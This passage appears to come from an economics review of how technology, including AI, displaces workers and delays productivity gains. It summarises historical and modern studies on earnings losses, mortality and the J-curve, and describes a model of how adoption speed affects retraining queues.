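The machines that made yarn cheap had already destroyed a larger trade, hand spinning. The economic historian Ben Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the British population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. His earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimates that spinning employed up to 20 percent of women and children. Women could fit spinning around other work, and in seasons without farm work it was sometimes their only source of income. Between 1760 and 1830, machines raised each spinner's output more than a hundredfold.

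Britain had no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. Around 1770, the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834, a government commission on poor relief received replies from 1,563 parishes. In 34 percent of them, women had little or irregular work, and in another 14 percent they had none. Schneider also compared places that appear in both sources. Around 1770, women could find work in all of them, and spinning work in more than 40 percent. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, and half reported only little or irregular work for women.

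The new factories replaced few of the lost jobs. In 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed other work. Some surely found it, but his sources cannot show how many. The parish replies are better evidence of a shortage of work than of its cause, since the population had grown quickly and more women were competing for jobs, but several parishes blamed the loss of spinning unprompted.

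National wage series can easily miss this kind of loss. Humphries and Weisdorf's income series, for example, covers only men. If a laborer's wage stayed the same while his wife lost her spinning income, the series would not show that the family had become poorer.

### US telephone operators

Historians can rarely follow individual weavers or spinners through their lives, but Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed US telephone operators, most of whom were young, white, American-born women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in over half of the US network, usually converting a smaller city all at once. Worcester, Massachusetts, switched in June 1930, while Lowell, an industrially similar Massachusetts city, switched only in March 1939. Feigenbaum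 and Gross could therefore estimate how automation affected operators by comparing those in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not yet switched.

Women are hard to trace between US censuses, which are ten years apart, because many change their names when they marry. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them using family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch, and weighted their sample to correct for people such records tend to miss. They matched each operator with working women of similar age, race, family situation and neighborhood. Then they compared operators' later lives with those of their matches, and tested whether the difference was larger in cities that had switched to dial telephones.

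After ten years, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, or about a third less likely. Most young operators would have left the job within a decade anyway. Those over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of it, lost more and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less, on average, than those of former operators elsewhere. This figure compares typical pay in each occupation, so it doesn't count pay cuts within an occupation. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had jobs a year later, although many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

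Women who came of age after the switch did much better. The share of working young women who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, but the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Overall employment among young women did not fall, though those aged 16 to 20 entered occupations whose typical pay was about 2 percent lower. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for the available workers.

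The estimated effect on employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide. Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a loss as large as the original one only at slightly above the 10 percent significance level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent. They also find signs that young women adjusted less well in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to create new jobs.

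### Measuring a loss with a comparison group

Comparing a worker's pay before and after a layoff understates the loss, because pay would probably have risen if the worker had kept the job. In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) therefore used Pennsylvania payroll records to compare people who left shrinking firms with people who stayed with one employer until at least 1986. Those who left had spent at least six years with their employer and departed between 1980 and 1986, at a time when the firm had shrunk by 30 percent or more. Most of them had presumably lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to how well they worked.

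The table gives average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, for workers who lost their jobs in late 1981 and for those who stayed. The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Group | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced in late 1981 | 21,868 | 19,759 | −2,108 |
| Stayed with one employer | 24,672 | 27,767 | +3,095 |
| Gap | −2,804 | −8,008 | −5,203 |

Displaced workers were earning $2,108 less than in the 1970s, while other workers' pay had risen by $3,095. The estimated loss is therefore $5,203 a year, or 24 percent of the displaced workers' earlier pay. This estimate assumes that the gap between the two groups would otherwise have stayed the same. The gap had been fairly steady for years, which supports the assumption. It began to widen a year or two before the layoffs, as struggling firms cut overtime or pay, so measuring from the last year before a layoff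 would understate the loss.

Five years after displacement, losses across all the workers in the study averaged about 25 percent of their 1979 earnings. Even people who found new jobs in the same industry had large losses, so part of their former pay probably depended on skills or wage premiums tied to one employer. The companion paper, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), found that losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with the local job market and the worker's former industry.

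About a quarter of the displaced workers never appeared in the state's payroll records again, and Jacobson and colleagues left them out because some had probably moved away or become self-employed. Counting them all as having no income would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. But the comparison group may make the losses look too large, because it includes only people who kept their jobs for the whole period, and some of the displaced workers would have left or lost their jobs later anyway.

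*Using Unexpected Recalls to Examine the Long-Term Earnings Effects of Job Displacement* (Kodrzycki, 2007) avoids part of this problem by comparing permanently laid-off workers in Massachusetts with others whose employers unexpectedly called them back. A decade later, the permanently displaced workers were earning 11 to 17 percent less a year than the recalled workers. The recalled workers had also taken large pay cuts on their return, so the full loss in earnings from a layoff was probably higher.

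### Losses when unemployment is high

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) is the largest study of how losses vary with the economy. It uses US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with an employer.

| Measure of loss | Better job market | Worse job market |
|---|---|---|
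| Earnings lost in the first year | 25 percent (expansion) | 39 percent (recession) |
| Earnings lost per year after 10 to 20 years | About 10 percent (expansion) | 15 to 20 percent (recession) |
| Total loss over 20 years, in years of former pay | 1.4 (unemployment below 6 percent) | 2.8 (unemployment above 8 percent) |

The totals discount later losses by 5 percent a year. At that rate, losing 1.4 years of pay is equivalent to losing about 11 percent of pay every year for twenty years, and losing 2.8 years to about 21 percent. Workers displaced in recessions start with a larger loss than those displaced in good times, and they remain behind because the two groups' earnings recover along roughly parallel paths.

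Unemployment may not explain the whole difference. Different kinds of firms close in recessions, and some of the jobs lost may have been unusually well paid for the workers' skills. But Jacobson and colleagues also found that, within Pennsylvania in the same years, displaced workers lost less in counties with stronger job markets.

Most layoffs do far less damage than these. US employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, job losses involve little hardship. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that only 18 percent of displaced workers had as much seniority as the workers in their study. But serious losses can become common in a severe downturn. Among men under 50 who in 1979 had been with a larger employer for at least three years, 16 percent lost their jobs in mass layoffs over the next six years.

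Economists disagree about how evenly displaced workers share the losses. In *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025), Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues constructed a separate comparison for each worker and found that a small number with catastrophic losses account for the average, while most recover quickly. Davis and von Wachter, however, cite earlier US research in which the median worker's loss was about as large as the average and lasted longer. If Hanushek and colleagues are right, insurance against the worst outcomes would cover much of the harm, but it would be hard to target in advance. In their study, workers' observable characteristics explained little of the variation in losses, which differed greatly even among people displaced by the same event.

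Displaced workers' earnings losses come more from lower hourly pay than from shorter hours. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, examined layoffs in Washington State during the Great Recession and found that hourly wages fell when workers lost their jobs, then recovered slowly. Losing an employer that paid everyone well explained only 17 percent of the earnings losses.

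### Deaths after job loss

Displaced workers can also die earlier. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked Pennsylvania payroll records to death records up to 2006. Among men who had held stable jobs, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. If 3 in 1,000 men would normally die in a year, this increase would mean 4.5 to 6 deaths instead. The effect then shrank, but death rates were still 10 to 15 percent higher than expected twenty years later. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

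Poor health could also cause job loss, for example if firms laid off their sickest workers first. To test this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, counting both the workers who stayed and those who left. Managers' choices of whom to lay off cannot affect this comparison, and its results were consistent with the main ones. Lower average earnings could account for 50 to 75 percent of the long-run increase in deaths, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25 percent. These estimates depend on the assumption that the usual link between income and mortality reflects an effect of income on health, which Sullivan and von Wachter do not claim to have shown.

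Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, so its figures may be unusually high. European studies from before 2009 had conflicting results. One in Sweden found extra deaths among men for up to four years, while one in Finland found none. Later evidence is closer to the Pennsylvania results. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of plant closures in Denmark, where mortality was 79 percent higher in the year of displacement and 11 percent higher twenty years later. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so losing health insurance is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase.

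Evidence about older workers is less consistent. Sullivan and von Wachter found little effect on men displaced near retirement, but *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* reports that sudden firm closures in the Netherlands raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points.

### Places that recovered without their former workers

A town can recover from an economic shock even if the people who lost their jobs do not. The best evidence comes from the "China shock", the rapid growth in Chinese imports during the 2000s, which hit US towns that made competing goods. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records from 2000 to 2019 to follow these towns and their workers. After 2010, the towns gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in factories.

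Few former factory workers moved into the new jobs. Most of the jobs went to young adults, many of whom had been below working age when the shock began, or to immigrants taking their first US jobs. The original workers mostly stayed in the labor market, but their earnings never fully recovered. Autor and colleagues found that through 2019, fewer people moved out of the places that lost jobs, and fewer moved in, although standard economic models predict that people will leave such places.

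Total employment also overstated how well the places themselves recovered. *Places versus People* reports that the share of residents with jobs stayed low even after the number of jobs had recovered. For example, a town that grows from 10,000 adults and 6,000 jobs to 11,500 adults and 6,400 jobs has gained 400 jobs, but its employment rate has fallen from 60 to 56 percent.

Lasting harm of this kind has also occurred outside the United States. A later version, *Places versus People* (2026), cites studies from Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom in which workers in industries that competed with Chinese imports had slower earnings growth than similar workers elsewhere. The China shock came from imports rather than a technology, though, and was concentrated in manufacturing towns. A technology that affects office work in every large city could leave displaced workers with fewer growing industries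 nearby, but it would be less likely to ruin a town that depends on a single factory.

### Wellbeing beyond income

Losing a job usually lowers people's satisfaction with their lives by more than the drop in income can explain. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who reviewed this research, report that the effect worsens the longer unemployment lasts. Daily mood changes less, and some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as those with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure and less on work they dislike. A survey that asked only about people's mood yesterday could therefore miss most of the harm.

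A new job may not fully restore people's wellbeing. Several studies find that it is still lower years after they return to work. A recent US study with improved methods challenged this result, but a German study using the same methods found harm that lasted at least five years after re-employment.

Lack of money is one reason for the harm. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted wellbeing better than anything else, although status, a daily routine and a sense of shared purpose also mattered. Social expectations matter too. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and daily routine stay the same, presumably because nobody expects them to work anymore. The 20 to 30 percent of retirees who feel they were forced out do worse than those who chose to retire.

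If AI removed most jobs, being out of work might carry less shame. But Chan and colleagues expect the norm of working for a living to persist in the short term, especially if only some occupations lost jobs. Such uneven losses are likely in the early years of a temporary fall in living standards, when most people would still have work.

Layoffs also affect people who keep their jobs. Davis and von Wachter found in US surveys that workers' fears of layoffs and pay cuts closely track the job market and rise quickly when it worsens. In the Gallup polls they used, these fears rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. Earnings studies leave out this harm because they treat workers who keep their jobs as an unharmed comparison group.

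### What softened the losses

A strong job market makes the clearest difference to how much displaced workers lose. In Davis and von Wachter's data, men displaced when unemployment was below 6 percent lost half as much in earnings as those displaced when it was above 8 percent. This comparison can't prove that lowering unemployment would halve the losses, but it suggests that general economic policy could help displaced workers at least as much as programs designed for them.

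Wage insurance targets the part of the loss that lasts longest. It pays workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time, but pays nothing to people who find no job. Suppose a worker who earned $50,000 finds a job at $40,000, and the insurance pays half of the difference for two years, or $10,000 in total. If the $10,000 annual gap lasted for twenty years, the total loss would be about $131,000 with the same 5 percent discounting, and the insurance would cover about 7 percent of it. Insurance this short could help less through its payments than by encouraging people to take a new job quickly, before a long period out of work does further harm.

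Retraining did not prevent lasting losses among the workers Kodrzycki studied. All of them had enrolled in a federal program for displaced workers, but ten years later the permanently displaced still earned 11 to 17 percent less than the recalled workers. Her study does not show what they would have earned without the program, so it does not establish whether training helped.

Evidence on programs for young people is more encouraging. During the Great Depression, the US Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men in conservation work. Chan and colleagues cite Aizer and colleagues, who found that participation raised lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent and lengthened life by about a year. It had no visible effect on wages or employment in the short run, so early evaluators would probably have judged it a failure. The same researchers found similar benefits in a randomized trial of Job Corps,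 a comparable program, in the 1990s. In Davis and von Wachter's study, men displaced in an average year lost about 12 percent of their future earnings. A gain of 4.6 percent would offset more than a third of that loss, but a 50-year-old accountant may not benefit as much as a 19-year-old with little work experience.

### Cheaper goods and economy-wide shocks

Comparing displaced workers with similar workers who kept their jobs cancels out any change that affects both groups equally, including lower prices. Suppose a technology lowers the price of everything people buy by 3 percent, and displaced workers end up with 25 percent less pay than the comparison group. A study would report a loss of 25 percent, but compared with a world without the technology, the displaced workers' real pay would have fallen by a little under 23 percent. Prices would have to fall much further to make up for losses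 of the size these studies find.

Consumers sometimes gain almost nothing when machines replace workers. Telephone companies generally raised their rates when they introduced dial service, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialing saved less than an hour and a half per business telephone each year. British buyers of cotton cloth, by contrast, gained a great deal from the machines that replaced spinners and weavers.

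A shock that harms most occupations at once would distort the estimates in the opposite direction, because this method misses any loss that displaced workers share with people who keep their jobs. If a technology cut displaced workers' pay by 30 percent and everyone else's by 10 percent, comparing the two groups would show a loss of only 20 percentage points.

Displaced workers would also have fewer other jobs to move into. Telephone operating made up only about 2 percent of young women's jobs, and other employers wanted typists and waitresses. If one technology could do both the typing and the switching, the next generation might not adjust so smoothly. Schneider argues that the first industrial revolution may be the only precedent for technological change on the scale that some people now expect. Recessions provide more recent evidence of what happens when many employers cut jobs at once,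 but they also reduce spending across the economy. An AI boom could destroy jobs while output and spending grew, so displaced workers might find new work more easily than those who lost their jobs in 1982.

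## The productivity J-curve in firms and national accounts

Studies of displaced workers show how long people's losses last, but not how long a technology takes to pay off. Economists often describe that delay with the productivity J-curve, in which productivity dips after firms adopt a new technology and later rises. (James Davies's J-curve theory of revolutions is unrelated.) Sometimes the dip is real, and sometimes productivity only appears to fall because the accounts leave out part of what firms produce. The difference matters for living standards, since an accounting gap need not make anyone poorer.

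### Investment that the accounts miss

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain how productivity can appear to fall. A general-purpose technology requires firms to spend money on reorganizing, training staff and writing software, and accountants often don't record this spending as investment. The paper's 2018 draft gives the example of a firm that moves its customers to online ordering. While the staff build the system and teach customers to use it, they produce fewer goods. The firm has the same costs and less to sell, so its measured productivity falls, even though it has produced a valuable ordering system.

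Later, the system helps the same staff sell more. Productivity then seems to jump, because the accounts don't count the system as an input either. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build hidden capital and too high once they use it.

Syverson (2022), in a talk also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, gives a formula for the effect on total factor productivity (TFP):

true TFP growth = (1 − h) × measured TFP growth + h × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

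Here h is hidden investment as a share of total output, where total output includes hidden investment. The formula assumes that hidden capital grows as fast as measured capital.

Suppose true TFP grows by 1 percent a year, while capital and total output both grow by 3 percent. Firms begin to adopt a new technology, and their hidden investment grows rapidly, levels off, falls and then settles down. All figures in the table are percentages.

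| Year | Growth of hidden investment | Hidden investment as a share of total output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −10 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

In year 2, hidden investment grows 37 percentage points faster than capital and makes up 2.7 percent of output. It therefore contributes about 1 percentage point (0.027 × 37) to true growth. This accounts for all of that year's growth, so the official statistics show none. Someone who saw only those statistics would think productivity had stagnated for three years and then boomed.

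### The US estimate

Nobody can observe hidden investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If a dollar of some kind of capital adds more than a dollar to a firm's market value, they treat the excess as hidden capital. A dollar of research and development (R&D) adds about two dollars, according to Syverson. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable data on individual firms for computers and software, so they used $10, slightly below an earlier estimate of about $12 with a standard error of $4. That implies $9 of hidden capital for every dollar of computers and software on the books.

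On this basis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed. Most of the difference came from software. In Syverson's figures for 2016, software accounts for 12.4 percent and hardware for 3.7 percent. R&D makes almost no difference, although it also comes with a lot of hidden capital. Firms have invested in R&D at a steady rate for decades, so the hidden investment and the capital stock grow at about the same pace and the errors cancel out.

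The 15.9 percent depends heavily on the $10 multiplier. The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, but a high share price can also reflect market power or a bubble. The estimate also does not explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004. Syverson reports that the slowdown looks even larger after the correction.

Other countries seem to have had much smaller J-curves than the United States. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that hidden investment caused official figures to understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points, but had little effect on the figures for France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. It suggests that European and Japanese firms relied on software written in the United States and were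 reluctant to reorganize. If so, a small dip can be a bad sign, because firms that invest little in reorganizing have less to gain later.

Some European firms do show the pattern, though. *Unveiling the J-curve*, by Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, found a J-curve in individual Belgian firms without relying on share prices. It used records of transactions between businesses, which show purchases such as design and training that firms rarely book as investment.

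### The slow electrification of factories

Electricity is the usual historical example of a long delay. According to Syverson, more than half of US manufacturing plants had still not electrified in 1919, 30 years after the industry had standardized alternating-current systems. A steam-powered factory typically ran all its machines from one engine, through a network of shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing the economic historian Paul David, write that this redesign took a generation.

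Computers also spread slowly. By the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit, they made up only about 5 percent of US business equipment, up from half that a decade earlier.

Both cases show that firms can take decades to adopt a technology and reorganize around it. But gains can arrive late without productivity falling first. The 1919 figure doesn't show that factories became less productive when they first installed motors, or that their workers became worse off.

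### AI in US factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of an early loss, from US manufacturing. It uses two US Census Bureau datasets. One covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, and the other covers about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017, whose growth the study follows until 2021. The AI studied included machine vision and systems that predict equipment failure, but not today's chatbots, which came later. Only about 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021.

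The table shows three estimates of the early effect of AI use on productivity. Each is for a one-standard-deviation increase in an index of how much AI a business used.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on productivity |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.3 percent lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2 percent lower |
| Plants with and without a reported lack of AI expertise | 44 percent lower |

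The first comparison could understate AI's harm to productivity, because well-run plants may be both more productive and more likely to adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore used a survey question about barriers to AI as an instrument, meaning something that changes how much AI a plant uses but affects its productivity in no other way. About 12 percent of managers said that a lack of AI expertise had delayed or prevented the use of AI at their plant. The other plants used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower.

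If AI use is the only reason for that gap, the effect of a full standard deviation is about 12 times as large (1 ÷ 0.083). Together with an adjustment for capital, this scaling turns a modest difference between plants into an estimated loss of 44 percent. However, it also multiplies the effect of any other difference between the two groups by the same factor. For example, managers who never seriously considered AI may not have noticed a lack of expertise, and their plants may have been less productive anyway.

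McElheran and colleagues tested for this problem in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with only one plant. In these groups, plants that reported no lack of expertise did not use AI more than other plants, and their productivity was not clearly lower. That is reassuring, but the estimate is still imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range from about 13 to 65 percent. It also applies only to the roughly 3 percent of plants that adopted AI heavily because they didn't lack expertise, and these plants had digitized less of their information than average. McElheran and colleagues do not consider the estimate typical. A loss of 1 or 2 percent is a better guide to the ordinary adopter.

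Plants more than 25 years old accounted for most or all of the losses. Many of these plants had relied on what the researchers call structured management, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Older plants tended to drop these practices when they adopted AI. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping them explains roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants, while the April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the share at about one-third. Firms trying to expand into new markets lost less.

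Workers also lost out early on. In the estimates based on AI expertise, AI use reduced the number of employees and, at older plants, wages. These estimates have the same weaknesses as the 44 percent figure, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The gains appeared between 2017 and 2021. For each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017, firms' employment grew by 0.8 percent more over this period than it otherwise would have, while manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. Their sales grew by 0.5 percent more and their productivity by 0.3 percent more. Younger firms gained the most.

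These gains are small compared with the earlier loss of about 2 percent. The two productivity measures are not identical, but the average early adopter may well still have been behind in 2021. The figures also leave out firms that closed, so they probably overstate the recovery. McElheran and colleagues cannot say when gains began to exceed losses, because they don't know when each firm adopted AI. They assume that nearly all the early adopters started between 2012 and 2017. If so, the period of faster growth began zero to five years after adoption and ended four to nine years after it.

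The data follow businesses rather than people, so firms may have recovered even if the workers they laid off did not. Towns hit by Chinese imports recovered in this way, without their laid-off workers sharing in the recovery.

### Real disruption and missing investment

McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mainly to real disruption. Lower measured productivity and profits would not prove this, because heavy spending on hidden investment would also lower both. But the researchers also found that unfinished goods piled up in plants that adopted AI, which suggests production was not running smoothly. A plant that stops reviewing its performance with its staff also loses hidden capital.

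The two explanations overlap. The time a plant loses while its workers learn to use a new machine is a disruption, but it is also an investment if the plant runs better afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their method combines the two, since share prices reflect the value of the reorganized firm and not how difficult the reorganization was. Part of the hidden investment in their US estimate could therefore be disruption.

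The distinction is often clearer for workers. A firm that assigns ten people to build an ordering system keeps paying them, but a factory may cut jobs or wages if its new system disrupts production. Most firms probably experience both investment and disruption, and national productivity figures can't show how much of each there is.

### Are AI gains visible in US data?

In February 2026, economists disagreed about whether the upward part of AI's J-curve had begun. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson concluded that the economy was moving from an investment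 phase to a "harvest phase". Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, sided with Brynjolfsson based on narrower evidence. Output in the information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. Brown thought overhiring during the pandemic could explain the earlier job cuts, but not why they continued during a boom.

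Brynjolfsson cautioned that only several more periods of strong growth would confirm the trend. The figures since then have been fairly good. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 2.4 percent on December 8. Productivity grew about 1.2 percent in the third quarter, an annual rate of 4.9 percent and the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are volatile, and Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that productivity grew at an annual rate of only 2.1 percent in the second quarter.

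| Period | Average US productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2 percent |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 percent |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 percent |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent |

US productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. The statistics don't identify the cause, and part of the improvement came before businesses could have used chatbots widely. Manufacturing, the sector with the best evidence of an AI J-curve, shows no upturn. Its productivity fell by 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019. Mutikani writes that economists and policymakers expect AI spending to bring significant productivity gains, which suggests many of them think most of the gains are still to come.

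The term "harvest phase" also fits 2026 poorly under the J-curve model, in which the harvest begins when hidden investment starts to grow more slowly than capital. If firms are still rapidly increasing spending on AI and the reorganization around it, official figures should be understating productivity growth. The error could become large enough to matter. Syverson calculated in 2022 that if every dollar of AI investment in Australia came with five dollars of hidden investment, the country's true output was about 0.4 percent higher than the official figure, and AI spending was much smaller then. Firms could also be harvesting earlier software investments while building hidden capital for AI, in which case national data could not separate the two.

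Slok's claim that productivity showed no sign of a change now looks weaker, but he was right that the data did not show AI to be the cause, and they still don't. Probably, productivity growth has improved and AI has contributed in a few industries, but nobody can yet say how much it has added to the national figure.

### From a productivity dip to a welfare dip

The J-curve is weak evidence that AI will lower living standards, because productivity and workers' welfare can move in opposite directions. In the hypothetical economy above, measured TFP stops growing in year 2, but true TFP grows as fast as before. Firms that build hidden capital do produce less for immediate sale, as they would with any investment, but owners can bear the cost through lower profits while wages stay the same.

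Pay can also lag behind productivity, so a productivity recovery would not by itself end a stall in wages. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay in the United States rose by 0.7 percent, less than a third as much as productivity. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent. Workers received a smaller part of the gains, but their average pay did not fall, and one year is too short to establish a trend.

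Syverson lists Engels' pause as an example of the delays that come with general-purpose technologies, but it fits the J-curve poorly because wages stalled while output per worker rose.

The length of a J-curve also doesn't show how long a welfare dip would last, because a firm's J-curve could end in five years even if the people it dismissed never recovered. Electrification took more than thirty years to reach most factories, and early AI adopters in manufacturing were growing faster within a decade, but both figures describe businesses, not workers. In the studies of mass layoffs, displaced workers were still earning less after 10 to 20 years, by which time many of their former industries had changed completely.

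A long J-curve might be easier on workers than a short one. If firms take decades to reorganize, the benefits arrive late, but so do many of the job losses, and some workers will retire before their jobs disappear. Job losses may also come at different points in the curve. In McElheran and colleagues' study, plants cut jobs soon after adopting AI. But firms may need to redesign office work before they can manage with fewer people, so office jobs could disappear just as productivity starts to rise quickly. Small effects on employment in the first years of adoption are therefore weak evidence that later effects will also be small.

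## Models of how adoption speed affects the length of a dip

No country has adopted the same technology twice at different speeds, so economists cannot tell from historical data how much the pace alone matters to workers. They use models instead. In some of these, they hold fixed the amount of work that machines eventually take over and vary only how quickly this happens.

### A queue for retraining

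Levy Yeyati assumes that AI eventually takes over 35 percent of labor tasks, and that a tenth of this change has already happened at the start. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest halfway and slow again near the end. If a is the share of eventual adoption reached so far and κ sets the speed, then:

yearly increase in a = κ × a × (1 − a)

workers displaced per year, as a share of the workforce = 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

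The product a × (1 − a) reaches its maximum of one quarter when a is one half, so displacement peaks at 0.35 × κ ÷ 4. Adoption takes about 4.39 ÷ κ years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Levy Yeyati mainly compares a κ of 0.30 with a κ of 1.

| | Slow transition | Fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 90 percent adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak displacement per year, share of workforce | 2.6 percent | 8.75 percent |
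| Year of the peak | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Total displaced, share of workforce | 31.5 percent | 31.5 percent |
| Displaced workers who leave the labor force for good | 8.0 percent | 26.0 percent |

Both transitions displace the same number of people, but about 2.5 percent of the workforce leaves permanently in the slow one, compared with about 8.2 percent in the fast one.

The difference comes from a bottleneck. Displaced workers have to adjust before they can work again, for example by retraining, earning a credential or moving. When few others are doing so, this takes between nine and ten months on average, a figure based on US training records. But instructors and training places are limited. In the main scenario, at most 2.6 percent of the workforce can complete the process each year, which is exactly the peak of the slow transition. As the queue grows, each person in it waits longer:

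completions per year = capacity × (1 − e^(−1.26 × queue ÷ capacity))

The average wait is about a year when the queue is 1 percent of the workforce, about two years when it is 5 percent, and nearly four years when it is 10 percent.

The fast transition inevitably produces a long queue. By the time adoption reaches 90 percent, after 4.4 years, firms have displaced 28 percent of the workforce. The system can have returned at most 11.5 percent of the workforce to work by then, so at least 16 percent must be waiting or have given up.

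Workers give up when an alternative, such as disability insurance or early retirement, looks better than staying in the queue. Fast adoption makes staying less attractive because the wait is longer and because more people finish retraining at the same time, which pushes down wages in the jobs they move into.

Fast adoption also brings productivity gains sooner, and large enough gains can make up for the extra losses. In Levy Yeyati's model, market output needs a 12.0 percent gain to break even. Of that, 8.1 points offset the lost work of people who leave and 3.8 offset time spent in adjustment (the figures are rounded). Welfare breaks even at a lower gain because time outside work also has value, which he puts at 58 percent of the earnings that people give up. The loss from people leaving is therefore only 42 percent of the 8.1 points, or 3.4 points, and adding the 3.8 points for adjustment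 time gives a threshold of 7.2 percent.

Levy Yeyati uses estimates of AI's effect on productivity that range from about 4.1 to 9.4 percent, derived from OECD work. The upper figure would be large enough to justify the fast transition on welfare grounds but not on output grounds, and the lower figure would be too small to justify it on either.

The thresholds are also uncertain. The welfare threshold falls to 3.8 percent if AI eventually automates 25 percent of tasks instead of 35, and rises to 9.9 percent if it automates 45. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the threshold to 3.4 percent, and halving it raises the threshold to 9.0 percent. At even lower capacity the threshold falls again, only because so many workers give up in the slow transition too.

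Nobody has measured this capacity, and Levy Yeyati treats the assumed limit of 2.6 percent as a scenario, not an estimate. In the United States, that limit would be more than 4 million people a year, while the main federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in program year 2024. The true capacity must be far higher than the program's, because many people find new jobs without formal training.

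His model also leaves out the value of skills useful only in the old job or industry, since workers lose these at either speed. These losses probably help explain why displaced workers still earn less 10 to 20 years later. The model is therefore better suited to comparing two speeds than to estimating total harm. It also gives a dollar lost by a displaced worker the same weight as a dollar gained by anyone else. Giving displaced workers' losses more weight would raise the productivity gain needed to justify faster adoption.

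### Why firms may automate too fast

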